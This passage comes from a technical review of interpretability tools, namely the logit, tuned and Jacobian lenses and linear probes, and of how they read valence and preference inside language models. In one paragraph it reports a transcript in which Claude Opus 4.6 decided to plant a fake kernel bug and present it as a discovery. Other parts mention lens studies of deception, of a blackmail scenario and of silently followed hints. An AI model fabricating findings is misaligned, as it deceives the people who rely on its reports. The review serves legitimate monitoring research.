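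A model can also use a property without its name appearing in a readout. In the same work, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude models passages with a distinctive tone, dialect or register, and asked either for the next word or for the name of the property. When asked for the next word, the models made predictions that fitted the property, such as "colour" after a passage in British spelling, but the property's name appeared at few or no positions. When they were asked about the property, its name appeared at several positions in the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which works in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but both lenses have the same vocabulary. If "sad" is missing from a readout, it may therefore mean only that the model wasn't asked about sadness.

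The opposite error is to treat a decoded word as the model's evaluation when the prompt only mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence after a prompt that named some concept. Naming the concept was enough to bring it to the top of the Jacobian lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added little. In Bianco and Shiller's game, where the prompt attaches pain to the answer 3, "pain" could likewise be decoded just because the prompt mentions it. A suitable control would mention pain just as often without attaching it to any answer, for instance as the title of a novel.

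Information may also be at a different token position from the one researchers decode. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that when Qwen3 counts items in a text, probes can recover the count almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) from the positions where the items occur, but the model produces its answer from the last position and often gets it wrong. Similarly, a state at the digits of a dangerous dose may contain an assessment that attention hasn't yet copied to the colon before the reply. Full stops, line breaks and closing tags are also worth checking, because the oracle lens's phrases at those positions were often comments on the situation, while at most tokens they resembled upcoming text.

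An assessment can disappear from the readout before the model produces its output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while introspecting, words about introspection ranked near the top of the Jacobian lens readout until the final few layers, where the predicted next token replaced them. Barez and colleagues put the informative range for that model at roughly 38 to 92% of its depth. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* found a similar decline in Gemma-2-9B using a fitted direction. When the model was prompted to deceive, the recognition score for the concealed answer reached 0.85 at layer 24 and then fell towards the baseline.

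This leaves few layers in large models where the logit lens is useful. In Lombardo and colleagues' 32B models, it hardly works before the final phase, and some of the layers in that phase may already be devoted to predicting the next token. The lens could easily miss an assessment that the model forms in its middle layers and never expresses.

### What a blank readout and a positive readout show

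A blank readout shows that, at one layer and position, the state matches the output directions of many other tokens at least as well as those of the relevant words. The state may still contain the information. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, likewise notes that the correct answer may still be decodable from a layer where the lens performs poorly. At the last layer, where the lens is exact, a blank readout also shows that the model is unlikely to produce any of the relevant words as its next token.

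*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives some idea of how often the lens misses information. The study checked whether a model's state at each step of its written reasoning already pointed to the correct answer, first with the logit lens and again with Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a second prompt and has the model put it into words. At mid-depth, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of 8,864 steps. On the remaining 24.4%, only Patchscopes found the answer, and the reverse almost never happened. Some of these may not be misses, because Patchscopes runs the state through further layers, which might compute an answer that the state didn't yet contain.

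The cut-off also affects whether a readout counts as blank. *Silent Dissent* used the Jacobian lens to measure how often the original concept survived in models that had given in. The rate was 0.00 in three of four models and 0.12 in the other when the concept had to rank in the top 10, but between 0.21 and 0.70 when it had to rank in the top 500. A study that reports an absence should therefore give the rank of the word it looked for, and show that the lens can detect that word at the same layer when the model is clearly about to say it.

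A positive readout is better evidence than a negative one, provided that it exceeds the readout for a matched text. It shows that information about the word is present in a form close to the output vocabulary, though the model may still output a different word. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that the logit lens could read the correct answer in 27 to 33% of the questions that Qwen3-Base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters got wrong. Ablating the direction that carried the answer lowered the answer's final score relative to its competitors by 1.6 to 3.8 logits more than ablating a random direction did. The information therefore influenced the output in these cases, but too weakly to make the model give the correct answer.

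## Can a corrected lens read earlier layers?

Two corrected versions of the logit lens multiply the middle-layer state by a matrix before decoding it. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained so that the decoded result approximates the model's final output. The Jacobian lens uses a matrix calculated from how small changes in the state affect later layers. Both lenses produce sensible words at layers where the logit lens gives noise, but their words have to be interpreted differently because the matrices are derived differently.

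### A lens trained on the model's own output

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer ℓ, they train a matrix A and a vector b, leave the model itself unchanged, and decode the transformed state:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector replaces the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix turns each feature towards the direction it will have in the final layer. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output and the lens's readout, averaged over many token positions. This divergence has the same formula as the bias of the logit lens, but it uses the probabilities at each position instead of averages over a sample of text.

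In the toy network, the logit lens's early readout for positive text diverges from the output by 0.66, using natural logarithms. If A adds the third coordinate to the first and b is zero, the divergence falls to 0.

Each A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer took longer and often worked worse. In the largest GPT-2, each of those matrices would have about 80 million weights, compared with 2.6 million for each A.

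Researchers train the lens on the model's own output, without labels. Belrose and colleagues argue that this training doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned, whereas a probe trained on outside labels might learn such things.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports tests of the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning it gave the actual next token a higher probability, and was much less biased towards particular tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did.

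A tuned lens also works outside the layer and model it was trained on. In Pythia 12B, moving a lens to a nearby layer raised its error only slightly. The error rose more when the lens moved from a layer with the extreme coordinates to one without them. Belrose and colleagues also trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On conversations, this lens matched Vicuna's output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse. Researchers can therefore use one lens to compare a base model with its chat version.

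Accurate predictions don't show that the lens relies on the same features as the model. To test whether it does, Belrose and colleagues used a method they call causal basis extraction. It finds the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing each state's component along it with the average over the data. They then removed each direction from the model's own states and measured how much the final output changed.

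At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. In Pythia 160M, interventions also tended to shift the lens's and the model's probabilities in similar ways, especially in later layers. The tuned lens did somewhat better on this test than the logit lens. These results show that the lens depends on features that affect the model's output, but a word in its readout may still refer to something the model has not yet computed.

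### How the tuned lens can anticipate an answer

Suppose the toy network's third coordinate measures how much a text is about funerals, and a later layer subtracts 2 from the first coordinate whenever the third is above 1. A funeral text's vector changes from (0, 0.5, 2) to (−2, 0.5, 2), and the network outputs "bad". During training, the tuned lens would learn that a high third coordinate goes with "bad". It would then rank "bad" first at the early layer, where the network has encoded only the topic.

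*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reports this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens also showed "Mars" at some layers, but ranked it below the predicted answer.

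Gurnee and colleagues found that in layers 0 to 33, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b. Since b is the same for every text, it mostly cancels when we subtract one text's readout from another's. The tuned lens would therefore add almost nothing to a comparison of happy and sad texts at those layers. At later layers, it might separate the texts well, but perhaps only because it has learned which topics usually get a sympathetic reply.

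### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, the entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit change in coordinate j of the layer's state, for very small changes. These slopes depend on the text, so the lens uses their average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

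The average runs over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J is the identity matrix, J h is just h, and the formula becomes the logit lens.

In the original toy network, the later layer adds the third coordinate to the first. The rows of J are therefore (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and J maps the early state (0, 0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5, 2). This raises the probability of "good" from 0.27 under the logit lens to 0.81, which matches the network's output. J also corrects the reading of the drifted network, where the logit lens ranked "bad" first for positive text.

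In the funeral network, J gives a different result from the tuned lens. Small changes in the third coordinate affect the first only if they cross the threshold at 1. The slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, so J is the identity and "bad" doesn't appear at the early layer. This is why the J-lens can show "Mars" before "red". A small increase in the "Mars" direction makes the model slightly more likely to say "Mars", but it may not change the result of the later step that looks up the planet's colour.

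However, a word can also appear in the J-lens readout before the layer where the model forms the corresponding judgement. In the original toy network, "good" appears before the layer that moves valence to the output direction. This happens because J includes everything that later layers do to a state in a regular, nearly linear way. If a model turned "lethal dose" into "dangerous" by the same linear step in every context, the J-lens would show "dangerous" before that step.

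Averaging over contexts can also hide information. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "good" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, perhaps because of a "not" elsewhere in the sentence. The average slope is zero, so the lens can't read the direction. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction v of length one,

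length of J v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final states. ρ_τ and ρ_c, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent that effect is across later token positions and across contexts, respectively. Ostrow and colleagues found that J-lens directions in four open models were more consistent than random directions. By this account, the lens should pick up a steady assessment of a whole passage more strongly than valence that changes from word to word.

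The lens also leaves out any constant that later layers add to every state, because a constant has a slope of zero. The logit lens has the same weakness, and comparing two texts at the same layer again removes most of the error. The tuned lens can learn the constant through b.

Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass through the model per coordinate of the residual stream, for every prompt. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, fitting on ten prompts was enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. Researchers can download fitted lenses for several open models from a public collection, *jacobian lens*. Studies fit the lens differently, so comparisons between them need some care. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues calculated slopes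 to the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which gave less noisy readouts.

### J-space

Each row of W_U J is a direction in the layer's residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. There are more of them than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough of them can add up to any state. J-space consists of the states formed by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of the states never explained more than 10% of their variation.

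This small part strongly affects what the model reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split a vector for each item into the part inside J-space, which held a median of 6 to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then swapped the model's choice for another item, using one part at a time and scaling both changes to the same size. The new item entered the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, but on only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

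Valence can be present and useful in a layer without depending on J-space, the part of the state that the model draws on for reports. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a wide band of layers, the model still classified the sentiment of texts almost as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero.

A word's rank in the J-lens readout also doesn't show that the word belongs to J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared the readout with the amount of each J-lens vector needed to build the state. Their rank correlation was only 0.24, and the amount was exactly zero in 90.9% of cases. The lens ranks each word separately, so "dreadful" can rank high just because its vector is close to the one for "terrible". Building the state from as few vectors as possible may then require only the vector for "terrible".

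### What the lens shows at each depth

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38, they contain concepts, including assessments of the text, that often persist across neighbouring tokens. Near the final layer, the readouts mainly show the predicted next token instead.

The early noise could mean the model has no such concepts yet, or that the lens can't read them. To investigate, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the state changed smoothly as they altered the blend. From around layer 38, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. They measured this without the lens, so something in the model itself changes at about that depth. But the early layers could still contain judgements in a form the lens can't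 decode.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, attribute the difficulty of reading early layers to the lens. They show that if a layer's states followed a multivariate normal distribution, the average Jacobian would give the best linear prediction of the average final state from the current one. Real models depart from this because later layers are nonlinear and the states aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output.

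Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are too far from normally distributed for the argument to work, partly because a few of their coordinates are very large. The comparison with the tuned lens gives this objection some support, since the J-lens should anticipate answers much as the tuned lens does if the average Jacobian is close to the best linear prediction. Still, Yan and colleagues' measurements are a good reason not to treat a blank early readout as evidence that the model has formed no judgement.

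In the middle layers, the J-lens often shows evaluative words that don't appear in the text. At the word "is" in the Tylenol message ("all my pain is gone"), before the user had asked for anything, the top tokens included "safe" and "safely" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. In the base model, before training as an assistant, the top tokens were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Only the dose differs between the two messages, so this is good evidence that the trained model assesses the situation while reading, at least in this example.

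The word "panic" comes from a coding session with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This is a single transcript, chosen because it was interesting. "Panic" is also the standard term for a fatal kernel error, so the readout may refer to kernels rather than emotion. Checking whether "panic" also appears when the model finds a real kernel bug would help distinguish the two readings.

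Gurnee and colleagues used better controls when they looked for signs of disagreement. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the readout. It was much weaker when they forced the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that didn't suit a third person described in the prompt. The model hardly ever wrote an objection, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the forced option.

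In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The word "damn" appeared on 82% of trials in the trained model and 30% in the base model, but never when they asked the models to think about the concept. They tentatively suggest that the model notices that it failed to suppress the thought, but add that the word might instead be a response to the instruction.

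### How the three lenses compare

To compare the lenses directly, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that require a concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often each lens ranked the concept among its top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhyme planning and typing errors. The tuned lens came last overall. It almost never found the concept in the association and rhyme prompts, where the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break.

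Ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept in multi-step questions also changed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one concept's J-lens vector for another's, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about the number of legs, changed the answer to match the new concept on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

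The tuned lens, however, was best at predicting the model's next token at every layer, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's weaker prediction as a strength, because a lens that always shows the coming token will hide the steps that lead to it. They also found the logit lens very useful in practice. In Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens's readouts become more like those of the J-lens from about layer 62.

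Results from a smaller model are mixed. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the directions that fine-tuning had changed in Qwen3.5-4B and looked for words describing the new behaviour. In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens gave these words a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. The J-lens rarely helped when they combined the layers into one ranking, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar states, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. This reduces noise, but the weights depend on labelled tasks, so the J++-lens is less independent of labels than the J-lens.

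### The failed replication and the public review

An independent replication on GPT-2 compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model would predict next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and better at only 1 of 23 in the medium one, where the median ranks were 221 and 220. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked this token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

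Most of this is compatible with the results on Claude, since the J-lens was the worst next-token predictor there too. GPT-2 is also a model family on which the logit lens works unusually well. But the replication's second test is harder to reconcile with the Claude results. The J-lens was worse at predicting later tokens at all five distances tested, though we might expect it to be better several tokens ahead because it averages over later positions. In the medium model, the gap grew from about 5 natural-log units at the first token ahead to 7.3 at the fifth.

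The main claim for the J-lens is that it reveals unspoken intermediate concepts, and the replication didn't test whether either lens does this. Models with 124 and 355 million parameters may also do little multi-step reasoning within one forward pass. The result is therefore strong evidence that the J-lens doesn't improve predictions in small GPT-2 models, but only weak evidence about whether it can reveal assessments in large ones. A study of valence in a small model should compare the J-lens with the logit lens before relying on either.

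Anthropic also commissioned a public review from an outside interpretability researcher, whose team reproduced several experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The reviewer was most persuaded by the experiments in which swapping an unspoken intermediate step changed the answer, and concluded that models have a kind of working memory. The reviewer describes J-space as a rough approximation to this memory that will miss some concepts and include false positives, and recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses about what a model is doing, but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them.

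One user of the public Qwen2.5-7B lens tested this by trying to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the user had required in advance. The lens stayed near chance on control prompts, so its readouts were meaningful and not false signals. But they weren't clearly more informative than the words of the transcript.

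### Judgements that need more than one token

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the readout contained only "black". The reviewer's team found that Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", and that these appeared at ambiguous sentences. An English-only vocabulary might have no single token for the same state. Differences in evaluative readouts between models may therefore come partly from their tokenisers.

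Gurnee and colleagues tried to overcome this limit with a template lens. They had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, and averaged the model's states just before the word was due. They calculated the direction that best separates each word's average from the others. On the blackmail transcript, this lens produced the whole word "blackmail". Its performance stayed roughly constant as concepts grew from one token to four, while the J-lens's performance dropped sharply. But the template lens is based on what usually precedes a word, and it sometimes anticipates answers, as the tuned lens does.

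### A valence metric built on the J-lens

One proposed metric uses the J-lens to score a model's welfare without relying on what the model says about itself. It has two word lists, one for flourishing and one for distress. Each list's score is how often its words appear among the top ten J-lens tokens, across a chosen band of layers and the tokens of the sentence that introduces a task. The valence score is the flourishing score minus the distress score.

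They tested it mainly on Gemma 3 4B, with 1,260 prompts. Each combined one of 105 tasks with one of three kinds of introduction (positive, neutral or distressing) and one of four versions of the user's mood, including none. Positive introductions said the stakes were low and there was plenty of time. Distressing ones threatened to replace the model if it failed. The distress score separated distressing prompts from neutral ones perfectly. With separate thresholds for flourishing and distress, the metric sorted prompts into the three kinds with 86.7% accuracy.

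Controls suggest that the metric doesn't just count unpleasant words in the prompt. A threat to the model affected the distress score about 15 times as much as a user's bad mood did. The score was also higher when the threat was aimed at the model than at the user or someone else. Almost none of the counted words were copied from the prompt.

The developers also asked three models to describe how the first message "sat with" them in one word: positive, neutral or distressed. The table shows how often the metric and the self-report matched the kind of introduction, on a smaller set of 120 prompts.

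| Model | Metric | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.6% | 43.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.4% | 50.0% |

These percentages don't show that the metric measures welfare better than self-reports do. The correct answer in each case is the kind of introduction the developers wrote, not an independent measure of the model's state. A model that calmly answered "neutral" after a threat would count as wrong, even if "neutral" was accurate.

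The metric also lacks a lexical baseline. Threats of replacement use different words from assurances that there is plenty of time, so a classifier that saw only the prompt might do just as well. Excluding copied words doesn't solve this, because "replacement" could bring up "failure" by association. The developers also chose the band of layers where words from their lists were most common, and the distress list is longer than the flourishing one, so the sizes of the two scores are hard to compare.

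As a causal test, the developers shifted the J-lens logits along a valence direction, which changed the score more than shifts along 200 random directions did. This shows that the score responds to changes in the readout it is calculated from. To show that the model uses the valence, they would have to change its internal state and measure the effect on its behavior. The signal was also weak by the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. For now, the metric is best understood as measuring how a model represents the situation in the introduction as it reads about it.

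## How does a linear probe find valence or preference?

A linear probe can capture a judgement that isn't expressed by any single token, because it isn't limited to the directions of the model's output words. But it has to be trained on labels, and it will use anything in the hidden states that predicts them, including features other than valence or preference.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that classes became easier to separate at each deeper layer of their networks, and attributed this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. A language model's training doesn't force its last layer to separate good news from bad, so a valence probe may well do best in a middle layer.

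### The procedure

Gilg and colleagues followed the usual steps when they probed Gemma-3-27B for preferences:

1. They took 6,000 tasks from five public datasets, including real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The label for each task was its utility score, fitted to the model's choices between pairs of tasks.
2. They recorded the model's state at the token that closes the user's message.
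3. They fitted a probe on 4,000 tasks and used another 1,000 to choose its settings.
4. They tested it on the last 1,000 tasks, with utilities from a separate round of choices.
5. They repeated the fit at 20 layers, from 3% to 95% of the model's depth.

The best token position depends on the property. Gilg and colleagues got visibly worse results from averaging over the task's own tokens than from reading a single token at the end of the message. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to capture the emotion of a whole story, so they averaged over every token from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, averaged over all tokens to reduce the effect of a prompt's length and phrasing.

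Many studies also rescale each coordinate to the same mean and spread before fitting, so that a few coordinates with very large values don't dominate the result.

### Four ways to fit a direction

The simplest probe is the difference between two class averages:

w = (mean state of positive texts) − (mean state of negative texts)

Sofroniew and colleagues used a version of this method for 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the states over 1,200 stories (12 on each of 100 topics) and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed enough of the main directions of variation in neutral text to account for half of that variation.

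A difference of means works best when the classes differ by a simple shift and the remaining variation is unrelated to that shift. Suppose a state has two coordinates, (v + n, n), where v is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text. The number n measures something irrelevant, such as formality, and averages zero in both classes. The difference of means is (2, 0), so the probe's reading is 2(v + n). A positive text with n = −2 therefore has a reading of −2 and is misclassified as negative.

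Logistic regression avoids this mistake by fitting the weights to the labels:

probability of positive = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probability. When one class is rarer, researchers can give its examples more weight, as Ball and colleagues did. In the example, logistic regression can learn the direction (1, −1), which gives (v + n) − n = v. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the label rise linearly with the state's position along one direction.

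The learned direction is more accurate, but it includes formality, which has nothing to do with valence. The same thing happens in real models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between trained probes and differences of means, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The trained directions were better for reading the property but worse for steering.

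When the labels are scores rather than classes, the usual choice is ridge regression. It picks the w and b that minimise

sum over texts of (u − w · h − b)² + λ (length of w)²

where u is a text's score. The penalty λ discourages large weights, which often come from fitting noise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives the exact solution, which for a single score is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀu

Here X has one row per text, and the states and scores are centered to have mean zero. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches that of Xᵀu. For two classes of equal size with scores of 1 and −1, Xᵀu points along the difference between the class means, so changing λ moves the probe between the two kinds of direction in the example.

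Ridge regression assumes that equal steps along the direction correspond to equal steps in the score. Gilg and colleagues used it to predict their utilities. The exact penalty hardly mattered, since values of λ from 1,000 to about 21,500 gave correlations between 0.862 and 0.870 on the tasks they used to choose settings.

Preference data often comes in pairs, with one chosen and one rejected reply to the same prompt. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, took the state at the last token of each reply and computed

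Δ = h_chosen − h_rejected

They then trained logistic regression on Δ with the label 1 and on −Δ with the label 0. Without the mirrored examples, every label would be 1 and the classifier would have nothing to distinguish. Subtracting one state from the other to get Δ cancels whatever they share, such as the topic of the prompt.

A linear probe on the difference between two replies' hidden states still scores each reply separately, because w · Δ = w · h_chosen − w · h_rejected. It can therefore only represent preferences that form a ranking, not those of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An early version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) found that a probe on pairs did far better than a probe on single replies, and concluded that preference is "predominantly relational". The corrected version explains that a linear probe can't settle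 whether preference is relational, and reports a gap of only about one percentage point between the two probes.

### What the labels define

Preference probes can differ in whose preferences they target. Sinha and colleagues took their labels from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferred and rejected replies. The models they probed did not choose which replies were preferred. A successful probe shows that a model's states contain information about which replies are labelled as preferred, but the model might still favour others.

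Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, trained probes on models that judge text, using the differences between contrasting prompts. The probes' judgements were more accurate than the models' written ones, which is useful for grading text. But they could only be more accurate by differing from some of the written judgements, so the probes don't simply measure what the model would choose.

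Ball and colleagues studied voters' preferences. They used material from voting-advice websites to train probes to recognise which party a political position belongs to, so the resulting directions represent parties rather than the model's likes or dislikes. Gilg and colleagues took their labels from the model's own choices between tasks, so their probe is the only one of these whose labels directly measure the model's preference.

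Labels for valence have the same problem. Human ratings of emotion words define valence as people see it. Sofroniew and colleagues instead labeled each story with the emotion they had asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write about, so their labels reflect how the model portrays each emotion. They used human ratings only afterwards, as a check. For the 45 emotions with ratings, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings.

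The choice of texts also affects the direction a probe finds, even when the labelling method stays the same. Gilg and colleagues refitted their probe five times, leaving out a different dataset each time. The new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original when they left out the harmful requests, but only 0.71 when they left out Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

### Why a perfect score can come for free

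A probe on a state with d coordinates has d weights in w and a constant b, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Fitting N examples exactly means solving N equations of the form w · h + b = y. If N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for any set of labels, including random ones.

In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three such points under all 8 possible labellings. With four points, it can do so for 14 of the 16. In general, the share of labellings that a linear probe can separate is

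2^(1−N) × (sum of the binomial coefficients C(N−1, k) for k from 0 to d)

The share is 1 up to N = d + 1 and falls to one half at N = 2(d + 1).

The states of Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 coordinates, so a linear probe has 3,585 unknowns, one weight per coordinate and a bias. Bianco and Shiller describe 36 versions of the prompt for their game, 18 with pain and 18 with pleasure, which give only 36 equations. A probe could therefore separate pain from pleasure, just as it could separate two groups of prompts chosen at random. Even with 7,170 prompts, it could separate half of all possible labellings.

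Bianco and Shiller state that they fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts. The AUC was 1.00 from the first layer onwards. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The first layer is the earliest point at which separation is possible, because all the prompts end in the same way and the state at the last token is identical until attention brings in earlier words. The score is therefore not evidence that the model evaluates pain in its first layer.

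Testing a probe on new texts can reveal overfitting, because a direction fitted to random labels does no better than chance on them. Reducing the number of dimensions also helps. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 questions and 2,048 coordinates, so its probes used only the 16 directions along which the states varied most.

### What held-out texts can and can't rule out

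Randomly splitting texts into training and test sets leaves the same quirks in both. If most of the sad texts are about illness, a probe that detects illness rather than sadness will do well on both sets.

As a harder test, Gilg and colleagues sorted their tasks into 14 topics, trained probes on 13 and tested them on the one left out. The correlation between the probes' predictions and utility fell from 0.867 to 0.834 in Gemma-3-27B and from 0.943 to 0.872 in Qwen-3.5-122B, so most of what the probes had learned applied to new topics.

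Gilg and colleagues also removed the probe's direction from the states, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. On held-out tasks from familiar topics, the later probes did almost as well as the original, but on new topics, performance collapsed after the first removal. They conclude that the later directions encode quirks of particular topics. Testing only on a random split would not have revealed that these directions fail on new topics.

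### Shuffled labels, control tasks and random directions

The simplest control is the majority-class rate. If 80% of the test texts are positive, a classifier that always predicts "positive" is right 80% of the time, so a probe with 82% accuracy has learned very little.

Shuffling the training labels and repeating the procedure should bring the score down to chance. If it doesn't, something in the procedure is inflating the result, such as choosing the best of many layers on the test data.

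Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The study shuffled labels among states at the same position, which preserved this shortcut but removed any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A valence study could similarly shuffle labels within each topic.

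A probe may also be flexible enough to memorise the answer for each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

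The real task was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, using states from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on this task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, although 71.2% on random labels is still a lot of memorising. Barez and colleagues still recommend checking probes against a control task in their 2026 survey.

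One way to check a probe is to compare it with a few hundred random directions. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so a random direction should barely pick up any particular property. If random directions separate happy from sad texts fairly well, the two sets probably differ in something crude that affects the whole hidden state, such as length.

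### Does the probe find more than the words?

A lexical baseline matters most in early layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could identify the input token from its state very accurately in the earliest layers. A valence probe at those layers may only be detecting negative words such as "grief".

The usual baseline is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones, followed by logistic regression. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared a probe for ten emotions with this and several other controls:

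| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class average, best layer | 52.1% |
| Probe on the input token vectors | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
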